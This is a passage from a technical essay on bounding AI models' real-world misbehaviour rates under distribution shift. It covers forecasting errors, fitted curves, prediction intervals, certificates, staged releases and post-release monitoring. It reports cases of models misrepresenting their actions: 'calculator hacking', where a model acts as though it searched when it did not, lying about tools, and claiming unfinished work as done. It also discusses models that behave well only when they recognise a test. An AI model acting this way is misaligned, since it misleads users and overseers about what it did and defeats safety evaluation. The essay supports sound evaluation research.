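averaged over the categories. Lower is better, and a forecaster who knows the true rate gets the best expected score. The simulation scored better than the guess in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the test of whether it was better). A given proportional error costs more when the behaviour is common, so a few frequent categories decide the average. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. Williams and colleagues had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistake, after they had seen the results, turned a small lead for the simulation into a small deficit.

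The simulation was more useful when rates had changed substantially. It came closer than the guess of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, where that guess is hard to beat. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will move.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations, which use real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave and cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three successive releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the Challenging Prompts on 16.

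Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism. The prompts drew no extremist content from any of the four models, so they predicted no change, but the production rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. GPT-5.4 also had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts about non-violent crime, but a production rate of 11.4 per 100,000. In the other seven categories, its failure rate on the prompts was about 60 to 1,200 times its production rate, so no single multiplier could convert these test results into deployment rates.

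### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error concerned calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had carried out a web search. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have caught the behaviour before release, but they underestimated its frequency in GPT-5.4. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, well below GPT-5.2's 11.0, and observed 35.2. At ten million replies a day, that is 3,520 cases instead of the forecast 170.

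Sampling error does not explain the gap. If 3 of 200,000 simulated replies were flagged, the forecast would be about the same, and the exact binomial upper bound would be 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the observed rate.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own deployment. Write 5.4→5.2 for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and 5.4→5.4 for the rate when it continues its own. The ratio of outcome to forecast then splits into two factors:

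observed / (5.4→5.2) = [observed / (5.4→5.4)] × [(5.4→5.4) / (5.4→5.2)].

The first bracketed factor is the environment error. Both rates come from the same model and population of conversations, so it reflects only differences between the simulated and live systems. The second is the prefix error, which reflects the change in conversations between releases. The two errors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

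Prefix error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment error must have been at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because their simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools that depend on outside state, such as a live search service, are also hard to simulate.

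A bound based only on input shift cannot account for this kind of error. In the 5.4→5.4 simulation, the test and deployment prefixes come from the same distribution, so total variation, KL and every other distance between them is zero, and the formulas based on those distances all give δ(ε) = ε. Yet GPT-5.4 produced at most about 4 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies in that simulation and 35.2 in production. If x is the prefix, this is a conditional shift, because the same x led to harm more often on the live system. An evaluator could include the state of every tool in x, but would then have to show that those states occur as often in the simulator as on the live system.

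The conversations also change over time. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt explain some of this variation. R_Q(h) is therefore an average over the weeks the developer chooses to measure. For GPT-5.4, these were the second and third weeks after release.

Later results suggest a more faithful environment, at least for ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the median environment error in a simulation of GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2. This figure covers only disallowed content, so it does not show whether the simulation would now predict calculator hacking accurately. OpenAI also now simulates both the old and the new model on the same conversations and reports the ratio of the two rates. An environment error that multiplies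 both rates equally cancels out, but the ratio forecasts the relative change rather than the rate itself.

The improvements also made it infeasible to validate the forecasts OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5. By the next release, the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison with production rates. A forecast adds to the record of paired measurements only if the developer keeps the measuring procedure unchanged until the outcome is known.

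Rare harms pose a different problem, because they may occur too few times in a sample to be detected. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 production replies found no new kind of misbehaviour. If, as the team assumes, the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times, this rules out new kinds with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. At ten million replies a day, a behaviour just under that limit would occur almost 290 times a day. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

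### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, can be used instead. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each wrote a new last reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader counted misbehaviour in 19 categories. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with rates of misbehaviour in production.

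On logarithmic scales, the best-fit line through the pairs had a slope of 1.2, where exact proportionality would give 1. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, a factor of about 11 in either direction. So if the WildChat rate is 10 per 100,000, a production rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000 would be within the usual error. The predictions are still informative, because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude and the conversations were two to three years old.

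WildChat rates also reflected some of the differences between models in production. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by production rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. On the old WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its production rate, although the models that originally took part in them did not show this behavior.

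The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is difficult to reconcile with the same post's average error of 3.6 times over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. An error of this kind is never below 1, so the two figures cannot both be ordinary averages of the same quantity. Perhaps a few extreme misses dominate the 37. Larger errors in the agent-related categories do make sense, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even the production data came from ChatGPT, where agents are less common than in Codex, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well predictions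 from WildChat would work for a coding agent.

Williams and colleagues report their own WildChat results for only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures look better than those of Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models and averaged some of their errors over different categories.

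Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit with invented scenarios, and the two methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairwise comparisons. No production rates were available for the other companies' models, so this comparison is only between two tests, which could share the same errors. They also raise the possibility that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common, minor failures rather than the serious ones it was built to find.

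### Fitted curves and worst cases

With enough pairs, it is tempting to draw a curve through them and use it as δ(ε). Williams and colleagues fitted such curves to turn Challenging Prompts results into rates. For each category they took the test rate x and the production rate q of the three earlier models and fitted

ln q = α · ln x + β.

This is the same as q = C · x^α with C = e^β, which has the form of the transfer exponent bound, with α replacing 1/ρ. But the bound must lie above every model in H, whereas a fitted curve runs through the middle of the observed models.

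The fitted curve for sexual content slopes downwards, which a modulus of continuity can never do. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the production rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. With GPT-5's point included, the fitted α is about −1, so a worse test result predicts less harm in use. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 6.7% on the prompts, for which the curve predicted a production rate of 54 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 110.

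Pooling many categories, as Sheahan and Carroll do, gives a steadier curve, but its slope mostly describes how common harms differ from rare ones, not how the production rate of one harm changes when a new model does better on the test. The gap between evaluation and production may also differ in sign across pairs. Hsu and Arnesen found that models did worse in evaluations than in production on long agent tasks at OpenAI, so averaging these with tasks that have the opposite gap would understate one gap and overstate the other.

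More pairs would make the average more precise but would not bring it closer to a supremum. For example, the curve would not show the harm from a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test until somebody had released such a model and measured that harm.

### A prediction interval from past pairs

A past record can still support a weaker statement, a range that will contain the next outcome with a stated probability. A simple way to construct one from the 20 GPT-5.4 pairs is to divide each observed rate by its forecast and sort the ratios. The highest is 20.7, for calculator hacking, and the next is 3.5, for extremism. If a new pair is exchangeable with these 20, the chance that its ratio exceeds all of theirs is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%, which gives

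observed rate ≤ 20.7 × forecast, with 95% confidence.

Supporting a ceiling of 0.1% would require a forecast below about 5 per 100,000. At 90% confidence, the second-highest ratio is enough, and the multiplier falls from 20.7 to 3.5. One category thus determines whether the 95% limit is tolerable or very loose. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithms of the ratios gives a multiplier of about 6, but this assumes a tail shape that calculator hacking already makes doubtful.

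The 95% also applies only to a single category picked without looking at the results, so in a release with 20 categories, about one would exceed its limit on average. The 20 ratios are not independent, since they share one model, one simulator and two weeks of traffic. A flaw in the simulator can push many of them in the same direction.

A claim about the next model most naturally treats each release as one data point. An evaluator could take the worst ratio from each past release and use the highest of these as the limit for every category in the next release. With three past releases, confidence in this limit is only 75%. Reaching 95% takes 19 past releases, all forecast in the same way.

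The exchangeability assumption requires the developer to train the next model, equip it with tools, simulate it and release it in much the same way as its predecessors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how this can fail. It describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring. No earlier ratio of forecast to outcome could have covered these failures, because no category existed for them. Old conversations would not have helped much either if the new failures need a model that keeps working long after a chat would have ended.

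### Choosing a model by its score

Past pairs can also mislead if the developer uses the evaluation to choose what to release. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured this effect for safety routers, which send each request to one of several models. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model in the pool. In one major benchmark, they identify that model from the evaluation results themselves, which is impossible for future requests.

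Bhatti and Vaddina used the published results of 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They held out some requests and chose a model either with hindsight, using the results on those requests, or in advance, using only the results on the rest. They then scored each choice on the held-out requests. When these came from categories missing from the rest, the model chosen with hindsight caused harm on 0% of them on average, and the model chosen in advance on 11.3%. The 0% is the "false floor" in the paper's title, a harm rate that a developer could not have achieved by any choice made in advance. Over all 393 requests, the safest of the 44 models caused harm on 3.3%.

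Part of the gap is due to chance, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by luck, especially when there are many candidates. To separate luck from shift, Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison with requests held out at random. Hindsight then lowered the measured harm rate by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the size of the pool, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole categories were new. On a benchmark of agents that use tools, holding out whole groups of tasks made the gap seven to nine times as large. However, only three of seven further datasets, which they selected by rules fixed in advance, passed their registered test for the effect.

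When a developer tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest failure rate, that rate may be low partly by chance. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this and keeps ε valid as a bound on R_P(h), but it cannot correct for a version that scored best because the test happened to contain the categories it handles well. Selecting a version this way can also make the prediction interval unreliable. If the developer compares ten versions this time and compared two in the past, the forecast for the released version is likely to be too low by more than the earlier forecasts were, and the old ratios will understate the error.

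## Ways to obtain a smaller bound

Records of past releases support only a forecast, so a decision-maker who wants a guarantee still needs the bound δ(ε). This bound depends on the test distribution P, the deployment distribution Q, the model class H and any labels from deployment, and a developer can change each of these.

### Testing on candidate deployments

The evaluator chooses P and can therefore put realistic inputs into it. Suppose each test prompt comes from a candidate deployment distribution Q with probability λ, and otherwise from a standard suite S. Then P(x) = λQ(x) + (1 − λ)S(x), which is at least λQ(x). No input is more than 1/λ times likelier under Q than under P, so the density-ratio formula gives

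δ(ε) ≤ ε/λ.

With λ = 0.2 and 3,000 clean prompts, the bound is 0.5%. It holds even for a model that recognises every prompt from the suite and behaves well only on those, because its failures on the candidate prompts still count towards R_P(h).

About 600 of the prompts come from Q, and 600 prompts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.5% on their own, so the 2,400 or so prompts from the suite don't lower this bound. A single failure in the suite would raise ε/λ to 0.8% but leave the bound from the 600 unchanged. An evaluator with one candidate therefore does better to count the prompts from Q separately, provided they decide to do so in advance.

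The mixture is more useful when there are several candidates, Q_1 to Q_k, with shares λ_1 to λ_k of the test. The ceiling for candidate j is ε/λ_j, and the ceiling for any blend is at most the highest of these. If five candidates each get 10% of the test and stress prompts get the other half, 3,000 clean prompts give a ceiling of 1% for every candidate and every blend. The ceilings need no Bonferroni correction, because they all follow from one confidence statement about R_P(h). But each added candidate leaves fewer prompts for the others, so a ceiling of 0.1% for k candidates with equal shares of the whole test requires about 3,000 · k clean prompts.

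The list of candidates can also be incomplete. If a share η of real use resembles none of them, the ceiling rises by up to η. Even for an established chat product, it is unclear which past traffic is the best candidate. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long window, which covers seasonal uses, and later found signs that the most recent data might have been a better choice. An evaluator could include both windows as candidates.

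The remaining assumption is that the same input leads to harm equally often in the test and on the live system. This assumption failed for calculator hacking even when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations (λ = 1).

### Protecting against a changed mix

Sometimes the evaluator knows what kinds of requests a model will receive but not in what proportions. Suppose a test has ten categories with 300 prompts each, and the model fails on none of them. The worst mix puts all real use into the category with the highest failure rate. Each category makes up a tenth of the test, so the density ratio is at most 10. If the failure rate over the whole test is bounded by 0.1%, the bound for any mix is 10 × 0.1%, or about 1.0%.

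The evaluator could instead bound each category separately. With a Bonferroni correction for ten bounds, 300 clean prompts give

1 − 0.005^(1/300) ≈ 1.8%.

Both ceilings are valid, and they differ because they guard against different errors. The separate bounds allow for the chance that any one of the ten categories looks clean by luck. The density-ratio argument uses only the overall result. If some category has a failure rate above 1.0%, the whole test is clean only if that category is clean, which happens with probability at most 5%, whichever category it is.

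The separate bounds can be better once failures occur. With ten failures in the 3,000 prompts, the density-ratio ceiling is 5.6%, regardless of which categories the failures are in. If there is one failure in each category, the separate bounds are about 2.5%. If all ten are in the same category, the bound for that category is about 7%, but the bounds for the other nine stay at 1.8%. The evaluator has to choose the method before seeing the results, or else apply another correction to account for choosing afterward.

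Knowing even a little about the mix helps more than either method. If no category can exceed 30% of real use, the density ratio is at most 3 and the ceiling is 0.3%. The evaluator can also match the test to such limits by giving each category a share of the test proportional to u_i, its highest plausible share of real use. The density ratio is then at most the sum of the u_i. If one category could reach 50% and the other nine at most 10% each, the sum is 1.4, and 3,000 clean prompts give a ceiling of 0.14% for every mix within those limits.

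All of this assumes that the failure rate within each category is the same in testing and in deployment. A category such as "medical questions" is too broad if doctors wrote the test questions and patients write the real ones. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible, but they also raise the ceiling, which would be 10% for any mix of 100 equal categories.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) replaces fixed categories with recorded variables. The user chooses which variables' distributions may change, which must stay fixed, and the size of a subpopulation. The method then estimates the loss on the worst subpopulation of that size. A subpopulation that makes up a fifth of the data corresponds to a density ratio of at most 5. In a medical example, the way doctors order tests may change, but the patient population stays the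 same. Without that restriction, the worst subpopulation also had a very different age distribution, so the estimated loss reflected a change in the patients as well as in test ordering.

This can give a lower figure than the density-ratio formula because it uses one model's actual failures. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, evenly across all recorded variables, its worst fifth also fails 1% of the time, whereas the formula would allow 5%. However, the method gives an estimate with an approximate margin of error, and both would be zero for a model with no failures in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues also point out that reweighting cannot cover situations missing from the data, such as an intensive care unit when all the records come from an emergency department.

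### Restricting what the system answers

A developer can also lower the bound by changing Q. In the invented example where tool tasks make up 0.1% of the test and 20% of real use, 3,000 clean prompts give a bound of 20%. If the developer launches without tools, only plain questions remain. These made up 99.9% of the test, so the bound falls to 0.1%, but the product loses a fifth of its use.

Switching off tools is easy to enforce, but excluding a topic requires a filter, and the filter's errors add to the ceiling. Suppose a filter is meant to block the 20% of requests that the test did not cover, but lets through 1% of those. The requests it misses make up about 0.25% of the requests that the system answers. If the model might fail on all of them, the ceiling is about 0.35%, most of which comes from the filter's errors.

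More generally, suppose the system answers only inputs whose density ratio is at most k, and these make up a share c of real use. The failure rate among answered inputs is then at most kε/c. In the tool example, k and c are both about 0.8, so the bound is again 0.1%. The hard part is estimating the density ratio for each input.

Some theory avoids density ratios. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that a classifier that may decline inputs can have a guarantee for any deployment distribution, even one chosen by an adversary. The algorithm uses labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. The idea is to decline an input if two classifiers that both fit the labelled examples would treat it differently. The guarantee limits errors under Q and refusals under P, but not refusals under Q, so a system in an unfamiliar setting might decline everything.

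The result applies to classes of bounded VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class of rules is. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives a guaranteed error rate of roughly √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. An error rate of 0.1% would therefore require about a million times d examples, which is impractical for a class as rich as large language models. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to systems that imitate an expert over a sequence of actions and can stop partway. This is closer to how an AI agent works, although stopping in the middle of a task can itself cause harm.

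A system that declines nearly everything is safe but useless, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, add a minimum level of service. The operator promises to answer at least a certain share of real requests and to get at most a certain share of those answers wrong. The certificate works as follows:

1. Fix a list of confidence thresholds below which the system declines to answer.
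2. Sort inputs into categories fixed in advance, and estimate each category's density ratio from test and deployment inputs.
3. For each threshold, use reweighted test labels to compute an upper bound on the error rate, with a margin for errors in the density ratios.
4. Use unlabelled deployment inputs to compute a lower bound on the share of requests answered.
5. Certify a threshold that passes both checks, or refuse to certify if none does.

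The number of labelled cases needed depends on the slack, which is the gap between the promised share of answers and the largest share the system can achieve at the allowed error rate. Halving the slack roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

Certification takes many more cases when the density ratios must be estimated. In one simulated setting, the version with exact ratios always succeeded with 16,384 cases, while the version with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576. The two versions also differed in other details, so this factor of 64 overstates the effect of estimation alone. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the exact-ratio version certified 583 and the estimated-ratio version certified 8, and neither issued a false certificate. With about a million cases, the estimated-ratio version always succeeded with four categories, succeeded 72% of the time with eight, and never succeeded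 with sixteen. If the evaluator knows only an upper limit on the density ratio and nothing about its pattern, Liu and colleagues prove that no method works in every situation, however much data it has.

The certificate was then tested on real question answering, with test data from SQuAD and deployment data from NewsQA, two public datasets of questions about written passages. It would guarantee that a model answered at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of those answers wrong. It was issued in none of the 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each of two language models. A later check against the true answers suggested that withholding it was correct, because at a 10% error rate the models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of the questions. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact issued a certificate for the weaker model in 99.9% of runs, although 28% of that model's answers were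 wrong.

Even a 10% error rate is a hundred times the ceiling the decision-maker in the running example wants. The certificate also assumes pure covariate shift and a constant density ratio within each category. When Liu and colleagues broke the second assumption in a simulation, the certificate became false, and the data it uses showed no sign of this.

### Labels from a limited release

In a limited release, the inputs come from Q, so the developer can grade a random sample of outputs and bound R_Q(h) without using δ(ε). The table shows how many harmless outputs in a row give the same upper bound as an evaluation with 3,000 clean prompts.

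| What the evaluator relies on | Ceiling from the evaluation | Harmless deployment outputs for the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 200 (the tool example) | 20% | 14 |
| Total variation distance of 0.05 | 5.1% | 58 |
| Ten equal categories in any mix | 1.0% | 299 |
| A fifth of the prompts from Q | 0.5% | 598 |
| P and Q identical | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Grading about 3,000 outputs therefore makes the evaluation bound unnecessary even in the best case, and a few hundred are enough in the other cases. One harmful output in the sample raises the number required, for example from 598 to about 950 for a ceiling of 0.5%.

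The evaluation is still needed to justify the limited release, because that release exposes real people to the model. The expected number of harmful outputs is at most the ceiling times the number of requests. Suppose the developer accepts up to six expected harmful outputs per stage. With an evaluation ceiling of 1%, the first stage can cover 600 requests. If all 600 outputs are harmless, the ceiling falls to 0.5%, and the next stage can cover 1,200 more. If those are harmless too, the ceiling falls to 0.17%, and the third stage can cover 3,600. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme for self-driving cars with the same logic, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". A developer who relies on several such bounds in turn needs to correct for using more than one.

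This plan makes sense only for harms that a developer can tolerate a few times. For rare catastrophic failures, *CUBICS* (2026), which also concerns self-driving cars, notes that a fleet would have to drive an impractical distance to prove safety by mileage alone.

The early users also have to be a random sample of the later ones. Volunteers for a preview may be more skilled or more curious than the public, in which case the step from early to general use needs its own modulus. Harm that appears only weeks later, such as harm from bad medical advice, is missing from the labels at first.

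Combining the two sources of data can lower the ceiling. If 600 of the test prompts were a faithful sample of Q, the evaluator can add them to 600 harmless outputs from the release, and the ceiling falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. If ungraded logs show that none of the ten categories exceeds 30% of real use, the evaluation ceiling falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, which would otherwise take about 1,000 graded outputs. The strong modulus describes a third case, in which a few deployment outputs rule out the dangerous models in H.

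Another way to combine evidence is conservative Bayesian inference, where confidence means a degree of belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes an assessor who can state only part of a prior belief, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method fills in the rest of the prior as pessimistically as possible, then updates it on operating results. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this to a self-driving car moved to a new operating context. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new context, confidence in the car was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raised it to about 89.9%, where it levelled off. The old scenarios are evidence about the new context only under an assumption linking the two, and more old data cannot make up for doubt about that assumption.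 The paper bases it on adverse conditions being rarer in the new context.

### Monitoring after release

A bound from a limited release can become outdated when users or tools change. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give a method for checking a deployed system continuously. It works like a gambler who bets that the failure rate is above a tolerated level c. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after t graded outputs has

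M_t = Π (1 + w_i · (z_i − c)),  multiplied over i from 1 to t,

where z_i is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if not. The bet w_i lies between 0 and 1/c and may depend only on earlier outputs. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

If the failure rate never exceeds c, each bet is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who cannot go into debt then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times their starting wealth. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the system, however often the developer checks. An ordinary 95% test repeated every day would eventually raise a false alarm.

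For example, let c be 0.1% and w_i be 9. Each harmless output multiplies the wealth by 0.991, and each harmful one multiplies it by about 10. If the true rate is 1% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 280 graded outputs on average, about three of them harmful. If the true rate is 0.2%, even the best fixed bet takes between 8,000 and 9,000 graded outputs on average.

The delay matters because harm continues in the meantime. If the developer grades 1% of outputs and the failure rate is 1%, collecting 280 graded outputs takes 28,000 requests, which produce about 280 harmful outputs. Slow grading can lead to far more harmful outputs. At ten million requests a day and the same failure rate, each day spent waiting for labels adds 100,000.

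A late rise in the failure rate takes longer to detect because the gambler loses money during the safe period. After 10,000 harmless outputs with bets of 9, the gambler's wealth is so low that detecting a jump to 1% would take about 6,700 graded outputs, compared with 280 from a fresh start. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by setting the bet to zero while the recent failure rate is below c, and by basing the bets on a sliding window of recent outputs.

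In one experiment, a monitor tracked the errors of a detector that flags unfamiliar images, while the share of unfamiliar images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The monitor got one label per step, and the tolerated error rate was 10%. The betting method raised the alarm on average 563 steps after the true error rate crossed that limit, or 349 steps with a window of 50, and it produced no false alarms in these runs. A plain average of the last 50 results took only 77 steps, but it exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate for 71% of the detector's possible thresholds.

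The 5% limit covers false alarms but not missed violations, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the system is safe. A model with twice the tolerated failure rate would usually pass the first 3,000 graded outputs without an alarm. If Q never changed, the developer could reverse the bets to collect evidence that the failure rate is below c, and that conclusion would also hold for the future. Timans and colleagues note that such assurances about the future do not hold when the distribution can shift in unknown ways. Monitoring limits how long a problem continues if the developer can respond to an alarm by withdrawing or restricting the model, but it cannot lower the bound on harm before deployment begins.

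The method also needs a label for each output it uses. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with the predictions of a model trained to estimate errors. This removes the wait for grading, but the error estimator must stay reliable on the new inputs.

### Ruling models out of H

The last option is to show that the tested model is not in the most dangerous part of H, the models that behave well under P and fail under Q. Evidence that the model cannot recognise tests would not be enough, because it may still fail on inputs that are rare in the test, such as the toxic language some users write in one of Srivastava's examples.

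A sufficient claim would concern every condition that affects the model's behaviour. Suppose researchers could list the conditions that change the model's chance of harm, such as the presence of tools, the tone of the user or signs of a test. Suppose also that no listed condition is more than B times as common in use as in testing, and that the list predicts the chance of harm on every input to within D. Then

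R_Q(h) ≤ B · (R_P(h) + D) + D.

With B = 10, ε = 0.1% and a perfect list, the ceiling is 1%. It rises to 1.11% if D is 0.01%, and to 12% if D is 1%. An explanation of the model that is accurate to within a percentage point would therefore be useless for this purpose, although it would impress most researchers. The explanation's error has to be about as small as the harm rate that the decision-maker wants to rule out.

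Evidence from training has a similar limitation. A developer could document that nothing resembling the test formats appeared in training. This would remove one reason to suspect that the model is safe only in tests, a reason that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training on honeypots did give. But D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed could change how a model behaved outside its test distribution, so a description of the training process cannot rule out a bad outcome. The developer would have to train several models and test each under conditions that resemble real use, to show that the process reliably produces models without the defect.

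An audit of the model's internals could statistically rule out defects that cause failures only in deployment. If the audit misses one in ten models with such defects, a guarantee based on it has at most 90% confidence against them. To show with 95% confidence that the audit catches at least 95% of these models, researchers would need to test it on 59 models known to have such defects, and it would have to catch every one. The 59 would also have to be a random sample of the defective models that training produces, so models with deliberately planted defects would not qualify.
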